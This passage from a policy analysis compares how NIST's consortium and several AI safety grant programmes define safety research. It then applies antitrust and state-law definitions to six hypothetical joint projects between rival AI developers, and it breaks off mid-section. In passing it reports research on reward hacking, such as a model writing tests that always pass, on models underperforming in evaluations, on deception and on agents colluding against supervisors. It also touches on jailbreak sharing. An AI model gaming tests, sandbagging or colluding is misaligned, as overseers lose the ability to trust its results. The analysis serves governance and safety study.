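### The NIST consortium and its changing subject

The government controls the scope of the consortium that NIST set up in 2023, whereas the developers control the Forum's. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) invited any organisation that could contribute expertise, products, data or models. Much of the research was to focus on evaluating AI and on approaches towards "safer, more trustworthy AI systems", which is a purpose-based definition. More than 280 organisations joined. MeriTalk names Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the members.

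Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract that sets the terms of its work with a federal laboratory. In March 2025 NIST sent members a revised version. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a Wired article, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It also dropped the development of tools for tracing content's origin and labelling artificial content, and asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias".

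Biometric Update describes the revision as an instruction to remove the three terms from members' objectives, which would be a bigger change than removing them from a list of skills. A member could still study how to make models safer if "safety" were dropped only from the skills list, but it would find this harder to justify if safety were no longer an objective. Neither account mentions a ban on safety research.

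In 2025 the government renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium named after the institute became the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as part of a continuing shift in approach under President Trump. In its formal notice, NIST (2026) announced that it was "revising the scope of the Consortium's research" to support techniques and metrics that promote the development and use of AI. NIST added in a press release that the group would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote the use of American AI. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

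The consortium's planned work seems to have changed less than the description of it. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* describes the consortium's six task groups. Three deal with draft testing standards, methods for annotating risks, and gaps in the science of evaluation. A fourth writes templates for documenting data and models, and a fifth revives earlier work on chemical and biological security. Most of this work could have gone ahead under the 2023 notice.

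The sixth group will work with IARPA, the research agency of the U.S. intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, attacks, and "flawed and inaccurate reasoning" in language models. The aim is to let intelligence analysts use these models with confidence. A method that corrects flawed reasoning would make a model better at many tasks, so this work enhances capabilities even if it also makes the model safer to rely on. In 2023 a member would have had to argue that such a project made AI more trustworthy, but under the 2026 notice it would be enough that the project promoted the use of AI.

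By October 2026 the consortium's stated subject had changed again, at least in name. On its page for new applicants, NIST invites them to help build "a measurement science for super intelligence". The fields of expertise listed there include security vulnerabilities, interpretability, evaluation, and the design and development of systems, but not safety. Applicants may also offer models, data or products that help "enable super intelligence systems development".

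On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. The new wording does not mean that the consortium's members have started to build machines that surpass human intelligence. Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* reports that the order kept the existing legal definition of AI. But TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that it also gave officials 60 days to develop a possible new federal definition. If the government adopts one, the consortium's subject could change along with the wording.

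Members have little say over the consortium's work. NIST may change the activities to suit its own priorities or the government's, and it gives the complete list only to members. In practice, NIST therefore decides whether a doubtful project falls within the consortium's scope. The agreement with NIST does not in itself exempt members from antitrust law, so a developer could still need separate legal advice on working with its rivals, even if a project clearly falls within that scope.

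The amended agreement also limits members' public statements about the consortium to a fixed paragraph, which gives its aim as the "innovative and secure development and use of AI". NIST has warned that it will take action against members who say more, and it wants to see drafts of opinion articles before members publish them. A developer that joined to do safety research may still be doing it, but it cannot freely tell the public that this is the consortium's purpose.

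In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and the spread of disinformation by AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. A test for racial bias in hiring would therefore have fitted the institute's remit in January 2025 but not in March.

Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from the names of their government institutes, but Britain narrowed its institute's subject while the United States widened its own to include innovation and adoption. If two developers had agreed in 2024 to do joint research on "AI safety as defined by the government institutes", by 2026 the British definition would have excluded some of their original work and the American definition would have included developing better products.

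### Testing agreements and a new standards body

Developers can also have their models tested without joining a consortium. In 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute signed separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on safety research and testing. According to NIST, these provided for research "across a range of risk areas", and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to each company in collaboration with its British counterpart. The agreements define the research by its purpose and leave the subjects open. Because each company dealt with the government separately, neither needed to show its model to the other. The antitrust risk is low as long as the institute does not pass one company's plans or techniques to its rival.

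In their 2025 pilot, OpenAI and Anthropic each chose their own tests for the other's models, so they did not need a common definition of safety. This avoids a dispute, but it does not exclude work that improves capabilities. For instance, a test of how often a model invents facts measures both a danger to people who rely on its answers and a fault that customers complain about. If the tester reports the fault, the other company can fix it and sell a better product.

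If developers extended this kind of testing to unreleased models, they would need written limits on what the testers could tell their own product teams. The Forum's list of permitted uses would be a reasonable starting point.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a safety standards body without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If other companies have to meet its standards, its scope will matter more than a research group's. A standard that set when developers could release a model would amount to coordinated delay. One that only the three largest developers could afford to meet might keep smaller rivals out of the market. The protection Congress gave standards organisations in 2004 would not cover the three companies' own conduct.

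### The White House accord

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House. According to TechRadar, these cover internal evaluations of models, independent external audits and oversight by company boards. TechRadar mentions no definition of safety research or exclusion of capability-enhancing work. A company can carry out all three procedures by itself, so the accord gives rivals no obvious reason to do research together. It also seems to leave doubtful cases to each company's auditors and board.

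The Super Intelligence Force, a group that Trump set up after the meeting, could still produce a federal definition. It has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to advances in AI, and its subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches.

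## Grant programmes and what they will fund

Funders of AI safety research have to choose between proposals, so they often describe the field's scope in more detail than industry bodies do in their charters. Most still allow capability-enhancing work. The clearest exclusion comes from the U.S. National Science Foundation (NSF), which in 2023 ruled out projects that would make systems safer mainly by improving their performance on ordinary tasks. The AI Safety Fund, which rival developers help to pay for, set no such limit in its 2024 open calls.

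### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund, an offshoot of the Frontier Model Forum, has more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Its funders are the Forum's four founding companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

The developers pay into the Fund, but other people do the research. This carries about as little legal risk as cooperation between rivals can, because the companies don't have to show each other their models or discuss their plans. The risk would rise if they met to choose the projects, since each company's preferences might reveal what it was working on. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, administered the first grants. The Fund told later applicants that critical views of its funders would not count against them.

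The Fund's stated purpose is to support and expand AI safety research. Its aims for that research closely follow the Forum's first objective from 2023, and neither defines "AI safety research". The Fund also wants to attract talented people "to build frontier models aligned with human values", which goes beyond testing models that others have built.

A much more exact restriction is that the Fund pays only for research on state-of-the-art, general-purpose models that developers have already deployed. This protects the companies' secrets, since grantees never need access to an unreleased model, and it rules out most projects to build a new model from scratch. But it doesn't limit which improvements researchers may work on, so even a technique that made a deployed model better at everything would satisfy it.

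The Fund gave its first grants to researchers it had approached, to develop new ways to evaluate the capabilities and risks of advanced models. For later rounds, open to any eligible applicant, it announced three priorities: identifying serious risks, assessing strategies for dealing with them, and putting safeguards into practice.

### The Fund's biosecurity and cybersecurity calls

The Fund opened two calls in November 2024. It initially aimed to support eight to ten projects lasting up to a year, with $350,000 to $600,000 for each. Academic laboratories, non-profits, independent researchers and "mission-driven" companies could apply.

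The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity lists six research targets, and its *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity lists four. The table's last column gives any commercially useful skill that each kind of study would also examine.

| Call | Listed target | What researchers would do | Related commercial skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Evasion | Measure whether a model can hide steps in making a weapon, for example by dealing with outside laboratories on someone's behalf | Handling long tasks with outside suppliers |
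| Biosecurity | Biological design tools | Assess the risks when a language model operates specialised design software, or helps people to | Using scientific software |
| Biosecurity | Research assistance | Test whether a model can combine findings, generate ideas and correct faulty procedures for a would-be attacker | Drug development and other laboratory work |
| Biosecurity | Acquiring pathogens | Test what a model knows about storage sites, laboratory security and ways around legal controls | Little |
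| Biosecurity | Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that clever prompts or further training cannot restore it | Little |
| Biosecurity | Tamper resistance | Build safeguards that survive when users modify a model they have downloaded | Little |
| Cybersecurity | Offensive ability | Test whether a model can find and exploit new flaws, adapt attack code and automate a chain of attacks | Programming and autonomous work |
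| Cybersecurity | Uplift | Compare people who have a model's help with people who have other help, such as internet access or an expert coach | Making workers more productive |
| Cybersecurity | Attacks on people | Work with psychologists to test phishing and other manipulation, including with images and video | Persuasion |
| Cybersecurity | Forecasting | Develop ways to predict AI's effect on cyber operations | Little |

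Six of the ten targets involve skills that customers would pay for. For research assistance, the Fund acknowledges that the same abilities could speed up legitimate medical research. A good test of a skill helps developers improve it by showing where a model falls short and giving them something to train towards. A successful unlearning project, by contrast, would remove knowledge from the model.

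Neither call lists ineligible subjects. The Fund describes its targets as examples and welcomes other relevant topics, so a project's purpose matters more than whether its topic is listed. In the biosecurity call, a project must aim at "evaluating and improving AI safety in biological applications". The equivalent phrase in the cybersecurity call can be read much more broadly. For example, a team could argue that an unreliable automated network defender is unsafe and propose to make it more reliable, which would make it both safer and a better security product.

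The reviewers had eight criteria, including impact, feasibility, relevance and ethics. None of them is about whether a project would make models more capable. The closest is ethics, under which applicants must consider the "potential downstream implications of the findings" and explain how they would handle sensitive discoveries. A reviewer could use this criterion to question a project that seemed likely to speed up AI development, but the wording doesn't require it.

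The Fund also prefers grantees to release their work under open-source licences, unless open access would be dangerous or compromise privacy. This eases competition concerns, because the companies that pay for the research get no exclusive use of it. But it doesn't restrict the results to safety work. If a grantee publishes a demanding test of programming skill, any developer can use it to build a model that programs better.

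### The National Science Foundation's exclusion

NSF, the main U.S. government funder of computer science at universities, set up a $20 million programme for 2023 and 2024 with two philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), covered systems that contain machine-learning components, from medical software to the general models that other products build on. NSF declared four types of proposal out of scope:

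- those that apply existing machine-learning methods without addressing safety characteristics such as robustness, rare extreme events or uncertainty;
- those that concern learning-enabled systems but do not also focus on their safety;
- those that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on standard performance measures "unrelated to safety";
- those about securing systems against adversaries.

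The third exclusion comes closest to a rule against capability-enhancing work. NSF gave accuracy on standard tasks as an example of the metrics this exclusion refers to. To apply the exclusion, a reviewer has to work out how the project would make a system safer.

A project to make a self-driving car's vision system recognise objects more accurately would be out of scope. The car would hit fewer pedestrians, but only because of the better accuracy. A monitor that detects conditions unlike any in the car's training, and then slows the car down, would be in scope because it makes the car safer even if its vision is no better. A reviewer can imagine two systems with equal scores on standard tasks and ask whether the proposed work would still make one of them safer. This only works if safety and general performance can vary separately, which researchers have tried to test by experiment.

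The rule has a considerable advantage over a purpose clause because it depends on how a technique works, not on why anyone wanted it. The joint laboratory's deception detector would pass because it makes a model safer by catching lies, and the improvement in the companies' coding products is a side effect. It would still pass even though the product team had paid for half of it. Under the proposed antitrust exemption, the developers could lose their protection because of that payment.

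If the laboratory's charter contained NSF's wording, a reviewer would also have good reason to reject a joint project to train a model to find software flaws, because the project would make the public safer only by making the model a better programmer. A charter based on the state laws' list of risks would allow the project, and the proposed exemption might too.

NSF's wording excludes safety that results from better performance. Safety work that happens to improve performance would still be in scope, even if the effect on capabilities were very large, as when a method for inspecting models revealed a much cheaper way to train them. NSF even suggested that safety may sometimes require methods for improving performance by directly adapting a system's internal logic. The exclusion is therefore narrower than the one described in *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on the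 forum LessWrong that announced the call. The post says research with "high capabilities externalities" is explicitly out of scope, which would exclude any project with large side effects on capabilities.

Techniques that make a model both safer and more useful are often hard to classify. When developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, the same training produces both gains, so neither is a by-product of the other. A project on this kind of training would probably qualify for a safety grant.

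Two phrases in the rule could also cause disputes. "Primarily" allows a project to get some of its safety benefit from better performance, but NSF did not specify how much. "Unrelated to safety" is even harder to apply. Diagnostic accuracy is a standard measure of a medical model's performance, but a wrong diagnosis can kill someone. General-purpose models that invent facts present the same difficulty. A developer could argue that almost any measure of error is related to safety once people rely on the system for something important.

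NSF reduced this difficulty by requiring applicants to define safety before they started. They had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and describe how they would measure it and check the result through rigorous simulation, prototypes and integration with real systems. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked a required section on any of these points. An applicant who could define safety only as higher accuracy would have had trouble meeting these requirements. For grants above $800,000, the plan also had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

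Rival developers could adopt the same procedure without permission. Before the laboratory started a project, its members would write down the safety property they wanted to improve and how they would measure it separately from general performance. This would give them a dated record to show if someone later accused them of using safety as a pretext. The record would be better evidence than the engineers' recollections, but it would not settle an antitrust case, because a project can serve safety and still harm competition.

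NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards under the programme. Only U.S. universities and non-profit organisations could apply, so the developers never had to satisfy the rule.

### Coefficient Giving's technical safety call

Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, ran a larger call in 2025. It expected to spend about $40 million on technical research over five months, with grants typically between $50,000 and $5 million (*Request for Proposals*, 2025). Its main concern was misalignment, the possibility that AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them and harm people in the process.

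Open Philanthropy's call lists 21 research areas, including interpretability, unlearning and tests of whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. It marked its favourites and said it would set a high bar for three others: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on risk, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. It also expected to fund some work outside the list, which it said reflected what its evaluators knew well. Applicants might have to connect their proposals to its reasons for making the call, so a proposal could be judged on its purpose as well as its topic.

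Open Philanthropy's separate guide to the research areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025), sets eligibility criteria for many of them ("TAIS" stands for technical AI safety). Some of the criteria implicitly exclude capabilities work. In the area on jailbreaks and unintended misbehaviour, for example, researchers are meant to look for cases in which a model competently pursues a harmful goal, not cases in which it hallucinates, misunderstands or makes a mistake. Open Philanthropy reasoned that incompetent failures will resolve themselves as models become more capable.

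This is close to NSF's exclusion, but it starts from the problem rather than the solution. Safety researchers should leave a failure to the developers if better general performance would fix it. The deception detector would qualify to the extent that it catches deliberate lies, but a tool that catches honest coding mistakes would not. Open Philanthropy admits there is "no bright line" between competent and incompetent violations. A model that deletes a customer's files may have misread the instruction or been removing evidence of its own error, and researchers often need a long investigation to find out which.

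Another area covers the "psychology" of language models. Researchers may study which of several options a model chooses and why, but Open Philanthropy did not plan to fund work on how models learn new skills or understand language. This limit excludes a lot of capabilities research by subject, so a reviewer can apply it without asking about anyone's motives.

Elsewhere the same guide invites work that could make models more capable. In the area on practical uses of interpretability, Open Philanthropy wanted better ways to draw out a model's best performance. Safety testers need this because a model that underperforms in a test, deliberately or not, may look less dangerous than it is. But the guide adds that strong versions of these methods could serve as "post-training capability augmentation". It gives the example that researchers might improve performance by finding and removing parts of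 a model's internal numbers that are merely noise. A developer could apply that method directly to its products.

Open Philanthropy also had a companion call for harder tests of capabilities relevant to catastrophic risks. The two calls show that a funder with a strong interest in safety may regard some knowledge about capabilities as necessary. Two rivals that banned all capability-enhancing work would lose these projects and might then underestimate what their models could do.

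Some of the criteria are precise enough to copy into a contract. For unlearning, Open Philanthropy required a test in which researchers make a model forget a set of facts, then give an opposing team the model's weights and some of those facts. If the team can use them to recover the rest, the model had not forgotten the facts. Developers who disagreed about whether a method worked could run this test, but there is no comparable way to check whether a project "promotes responsible development".

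### The British institute's Challenge Fund and Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute launched its Challenge Fund in March 2025, shortly after the institute's name and remit changed. The UK government said the fund totalled £5 million and linked it to the institute's renewed focus on security. Universities and non-profits in any country could apply for £50,000 to £200,000. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*, a listing for applicants, names safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience as the fund's four priority areas.

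The AI Security Institute's notice *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025) describes the fund's scope as "broadly constructed" to cover projects that contribute to the overall field of safe AI development. The institute also welcomed other innovative topics on safe and secure AI development. A project to make models follow instructions more reliably would easily fit that scope.

One condition could still keep out some capabilities work. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* says applicants should offer research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Companies already have commercial reasons to pay for techniques that make their models more useful, so an applicant would struggle to show that such work depended on a public grant. The condition is imperfect, because a university may need a grant to do research that a company would gladly do anyway. It might work better for a joint laboratory,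 because the members could ask whether either of them would have done the project alone to improve its products.

The AI Security Institute opened a larger programme, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with £15 million. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists a coalition of supporters that includes Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It sets out two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them.

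The Alignment Project accepts proposals for research that "contributes to AI alignment and control", and lists priorities to guide applicants. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* (2025) explains that the funder decides doubtful cases. The five criteria are relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver, and none of them counts against research that also increases capability. The innovation and actionability criteria may even favour such research, because developers are more likely to adopt a technique that also improves a product.

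The programme is unusual in letting companies apply, and some receive their support as venture capital. Venture investors want a start-up to sell something, and a start-up that makes AI agents safer to deploy will usually want to make them more useful as well. This kind of investment therefore gives recipients a reason to develop dual-use techniques.

The AI Security Institute also published answers to applicants' questions in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). They are the closest thing in these programmes to public rulings on doubtful cases. Software and hardware security is in scope "if linked to AI safety and security risks", and so is data privacy. Research on new threats is admissible if it is relevant to AI safety and potentially useful. Topics outside the priority areas can also qualify if they are innovative and relevant to AI safety. The answers establish which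 fields are eligible, but applicants must work out for themselves what counts as a link or as relevance.

Recipients keep the intellectual property they develop, but they grant the Alignment Project a worldwide, royalty-free licence that it can pass on to others. The published answer contains no restriction to safety uses. The funding agreement would determine whether the licence could benefit Anthropic or Amazon. A consortium of rivals that copied this arrangement would need to decide whether members could use the results in their products.

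### Funding capabilities for the sake of safety

Some funders treat more capable AI systems as a way to improve safety. The safety programme of the Foresight Institute, a U.S. non-profit, includes AI agents that automate research. The argument for including them is that AI developers are already automating their own work, and safety researchers who do everything by hand may fall behind.

The objection is that an agent able to design and run safety experiments can probably run other machine-learning experiments too. NSF's rule would exclude such an agent if it contributed to safety mainly by being better at research in general. The proposed antitrust exemption might even class the agent as a danger under category E, which concerns AI that helps to improve AI. Two developers could therefore build a research agent together as a safety project while a rival group of experts studied it as a risk.

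The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on cooperation among AI systems and between them and people. This research is hard to separate from work on capabilities, because cooperation is itself a skill. An agent that negotiates well can settle a conflict, win a better deal for its owner or collude with other agents against the people supervising them. A ban on improving capabilities would exclude much of the field, so a funder has to judge which skills make the world safer on balance.

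### How the scopes compare

| Programme | Purpose | List | Exclusion | Treatment of capability-enhancing work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, 2024 calls | Evaluate and improve AI safety in biological and cybersecurity applications | Ten targets, as examples only | No subject named; limited mainly to advanced deployed models | No test; many targets measure commercially useful skills |
| NSF, 2023 | Design systems whose safety researchers can support with rigorous evidence | Examples of safety properties, such as robustness | Four types of proposal | Out of scope if safety comes mainly from better standard performance; side effects allowed |
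| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | Understand and reduce the risk of misaligned AI | 21 areas, with some money for other work | Criteria within particular areas | Filters out failures that better models would outgrow, but invites some work that could augment a model |
| Challenge Fund, 2025 | Contribute to safe and secure AI development | Four priority areas; others welcome | None in the public notice | No direct test; research must depend on the grant |
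| Alignment Project, 2025 | Reduce risks from misaligned AI | Priority areas; others possible | None in the application guidance | No test; some funders invest in commercial products |

The funders disagree about security at least as much as about capabilities. NSF would not fund a project to make a model resist jailbreaks, because it excluded all defence against adversaries. Coefficient Giving would consider the project, but prefers research on misbehaviour that nobody provoked. The AI Safety Fund asked for safeguards that attackers cannot remove. Two developers that agreed to do "AI safety research as major funders define it" would not know whether their agreement covered work on jailbreaks, which Frontier Model Forum members already share with each other.

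### Why grant scopes are weak evidence about rivals

Most of these rules govern independent researchers, who would gain little beyond the grant by interpreting them loosely. A company would have a much stronger reason to do so if it could get a rival's engineers to help improve its product. The Alignment Project accepts joint applications and applications from companies, but a grant would not exempt its recipients from antitrust law.

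Funders can also use vague rules, because reviewers who suspect that a project is really about capabilities can give the money to a better one without having to prove it. In a lawsuit over an exemption, the court would have to decide whether the developers' project qualified and explain its decision. Wording that works well for a panel of experts with a limited budget could therefore lead to years of litigation if it were used in a legal exemption.

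Funders mostly judge a research plan before anyone knows what it will produce. NSF required annual reports and the Alignment Project pays in stages, so both could notice if a project changed direction. But a grant may end before anyone discovers that the technique it funded improves products. By then the funder has little reason to revisit its decision, though a competitor or customer might have good reason to sue.

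Lists of successful projects would help only a little, because they show what a funder accepted but not the limits of what it would accept. Rejected proposals would be more informative. NSF gives applicants their full reviews without the reviewers' names, but otherwise keeps the reviews confidential. The Alignment Project gives unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, but it removes project-specific details from applicants' questions and publishes the answers. It could publish its reasons for rejecting borderline proposals in the same way.

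## Six collaborations tested against the definitions

The definitions are easier to compare when each one has to deal with the same work. Suppose that two rival developers propose six projects:

1. They tell each other about jailbreaks and about accounts that seem to be copying their models.
2. They jointly test their unreleased models for dangerous skills in biology and hacking. To find out what each model can do at its best, the testers give it good tools, careful instructions and many attempts.
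3. They build an interpretability tool that traces a model's behaviour to its causes. Safety researchers want it for detecting deception, and product engineers want it for finding faults in training.
4. They develop a training method against *reward hacking*, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. The method also raises the model's real task scores.
5. They run AI agents that do alignment research, which aims to make models pursue the goals people intend.
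6. They agree not to release their next models until both have finished the tests for dangerous capabilities.

The table applies five definitions to each project: the definition of a joint venture in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (the cooperative research Act), the proposed exemption, the three categories of information that Frontier Model Forum members may share, the exclusions in NSF's 2023 call, and the catastrophic-risk list in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). SB 53 does not define research, so the last column assumes a charter that permits "research to assess or mitigate" the risks on its list.

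| Project | Cooperative research Act | Proposed exemption | Forum's sharing scope | NSF exclusions | SB 53 risk list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of jailbreaks and copying | Arguable | Inside | Arguable | Outside | Arguable |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Inside | Inside | Arguable | Arguable | Inside |
| Interpretability tool | Inside | Arguable | Outside | Inside | Arguable |
| Method against reward hacking | Inside | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
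| Agents that do alignment research | Inside | Arguable | Outside | Arguable | Inside |
| Agreed delay of release | Outside | Inside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

These verdicts are interpretations of the texts and have no legal force. "Arguable" means a competent lawyer could defend either answer. A project outside a definition may still be lawful. Only the first two definitions relate to protection from antitrust suits.

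### Signs of jailbreaks and copying

The proposed exemption suits this project best. In the U.S. Senate bill, unauthorised access includes unauthorised use, so the developers need not show that a copier broke in. The developers often will not know at first whether a suspicious account belongs to a Chinese laboratory or an American student, but the exemption should still apply because the bill also covers work to identify or investigate a potential risk. If they found that the copier was a domestic start-up that posed no listed danger, they would lose protection for any further exchange about it.

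The Frontier Model Forum gives jailbreaks as an example of what its members may share information about, so the only doubt is whether they may also share information about copying. It is unclear whether "unauthorized access" covers copying, because a copier may be a paying customer who merely breaks the terms of use. The signs of copying are also ambiguous. According to the Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), a copier may ask a model to write out its reasoning, criticise someone else's reasoning, or grade answers and explain its marks, but people also make these requests for benign reasons. Three members have reportedly exchanged information about copying anyway, so they seem to read "access" broadly.

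The U.S. cooperative research Act lets a joint venture collect and exchange "research or production information", but it is unclear whether that phrase covers what the partners would share. Just Security cites a think tank's list of useful signs: account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts (prompts turned into codes that companies can match without reading the originals). Developers collect most of this while serving customers, which sounds more like sales than research. The partners could argue that a developer produces its service by answering prompts, so records of those prompts are production information.

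SB 53 covers jailbreaks that get a model to give expert help with a weapon, but it does not list copying models. The "theft" in its list means theft committed by a model. The developers would have to argue that a copy without safeguards could help someone build a weapon, and that their release of the original would "materially contribute" to the harm. A critic could answer that the copier caused the harm.

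NSF ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries, so this project is outside its scope even though it would not make any model more capable.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Joint testing counts as experimentation under the cooperative research Act and as a way to assess a listed risk under the SB 53 charter. The proposed exemption explicitly covers testing and evaluation. Getting the best performance out of a model is part of testing it, so it is hard to call that a separate purpose.

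The dispute would be over how the results are used after the test. If the testers find that a certain set of tools and instructions doubles a model's success at finding software flaws, the other developer's product team would want to use it. That developer could then lose its exemption under the bill's limits on later use. A plaintiff would therefore look for the same tools and instructions in the developer's coding product and have little reason to challenge the test itself.

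In the Forum's definition, the unclear phrase is "capabilities related to", which introduces its examples of dangerous capabilities. A finding that a model can plan a cyberattack is clearly information about such a capability. The method used to bring out that skill may be too, but it is also general engineering knowledge. Access to an unreleased model is even harder to describe as information. On a cautious reading, each developer would test its own model and share only the result with the other.

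NSF's exclusion for safety gained through better performance does not apply, because the better performance in this project produces knowledge about the model and does not itself make anything safer. The project is harder to fit under the phrase "securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". Someone who wants help with a biological weapon is an adversary, but a test measures the danger without securing the system against it. Testing whether a model would evade supervision on its own initiative avoids this problem. NSF also wrote that fixed sets of test questions give "only limited assurance" in unfamiliar conditions, so it would probably have wanted more than a benchmark score.

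### The interpretability tool

Published work describes the second use of such a tool. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, and suggests using it both to debug undesirable behaviour and to select training data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes two cases in which interpretability improved performance. In one, a model got better at assessing knee osteoarthritis from X-rays after medical experts edited its predictions. In the other, researchers strengthened a language model's internal features for regular expressions (patterns for searching text), and the model did better on tasks that required such patterns.

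The tool can also become part of training. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses attribution scores, which estimate how much each piece of text contributed to a model's error, to track failures during training. It proposes that developers could also use the scores to focus training on the pieces that matter.

The project may not qualify for the proposed exemption, because more than "an insubstantial part of the relevant action" may serve other purposes. If the two developers described their tool the way Quirke and colleagues describe theirs, they would put the second purpose in writing. Even if their project plan mentioned only deception, a plaintiff could question the product engineers who had asked for the tool.

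The word "mitigate" in the SB 53 charter may not cover software that finds both deception and mislabelled training data. Finding deception helps to mitigate loss of control, but finding mislabelled data usually does not.

The other three answers are clearer. A method for inspecting models is a basic engineering technique under the cooperative research Act, and NSF expressly invited new methods for interpreting the internal logic of models. The method falls outside the Frontier Model Forum's scope because it is not a vulnerability, a threat or a dangerous capability, although members could tell each other about a security flaw it exposed. That scope may widen, because the Forum said in February 2026 that it wanted to use its sharing arrangements to develop and share tools too sensitive for public release.

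### Agents that do alignment research

Running many research agents takes a lot of computing power. Felstead lists shared computing for safety work as a form of collaboration, partly because it could stop companies from neglecting safety when resources are short. The proposed exemption would count the shared chips and software as assistance, and its covered purposes include keeping models under human control.

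It is unclear what counts as the "relevant action". If it is a single run in which the agents investigate deception, the purpose is exclusive. If it is building and improving the agents, a court might doubt this, because the same system could later work on either company's products. The agents might also discover something that makes models more capable. If the project violated antitrust law and was likely to increase covered risks overall, the Attorney General could seek an injunction.

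Whether the project fits NSF's definition depends on the phrase "primarily as a downstream effect". If the partners use existing agents, they improve no performance measure, and a reviewer can judge the project by what the agents study. If they spend the first year making the agents better researchers, most of the safety benefit comes from better general performance, and the project probably falls outside the definition. NSF also required a definition of safety in advance, which the partners would struggle to give for agents that choose their own questions.

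The SB 53 charter doesn't have this difficulty, because alignment research is about loss of control, which is on the list, and nothing in the list depends on who or what does the research. However, SB 53 treats the agents themselves as a possible danger. It requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies.

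The cooperative research Act covers the experiments regardless of what the agents find. The Forum's scope does not cover them, because its members exchange information under that agreement but do not run joint research. Members could still report how well the agents worked without supervision, since the Forum lists model autonomy as a capability of concern.

### The agreed delay

Of the five texts, only the proposed exemption covers the delay. The developers would have to give the required notice and limit the tests to covered risks. If they also waited for tests of how often their models invent facts, part of the delay would serve product quality, and its exclusive purpose could be challenged.

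The cooperative research Act excludes agreements that restrict the "provision" of a product, so ordinary antitrust law would apply. Felstead notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes declined to apply the per se rule to output restrictions, either because judges had little experience of the arrangement or because the product could not exist without some agreement between rivals. Sports leagues are the standard example of the second reason, since teams must agree on rules before they can play. Developers could use the first argument, but the second is weak because each can release a model without the other.

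A promise can also combine delay with joint work. OpenAI promises in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence, which it defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Felstead thinks this promise could become an anticompetitive agreement once the other company accepted the help. The assistance could qualify as a joint venture under the cooperative research Act, but the promise to stop competing would not.

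A delay is not information, so the Forum's scope does not cover it. It falls outside the NSF and SB 53 definitions only because it is not research. Delay is not among NSF's four exclusions, and it may well mitigate a catastrophic risk. If the SB 53 charter permitted "work to mitigate" those risks and left out the word "research", it would cover the agreement to delay.

### The method against reward hacking

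This project is arguable under four of the five definitions. The reason is that a good cure for reward hacking usually improves the product.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gives an example from coding, where it counted a response as reward hacking if the model gave a wrong solution and also wrote its own test function that would always report success. After ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, the rate reached 53.6 percent even under an instruction that expressly prohibited the cheating. The researchers' own method suppressed the cheating and kept the gain in accuracy. A heavier penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour also suppressed the cheating, but accuracy stayed within three points of its level before training.

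In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) studied training on clinical counselling and creative writing tasks, where a second model scores the answers. When they trained on that score alone, it kept rising while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. In their method, a language model periodically reviews the training answers and writes penalties for habits that the scoring model seems to reward by mistake. A judge then applies the penalties to every answer. With these penalties, training could continue for longer, and the final model did better on the outside benchmarks.

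Each definition runs into trouble at a different word:

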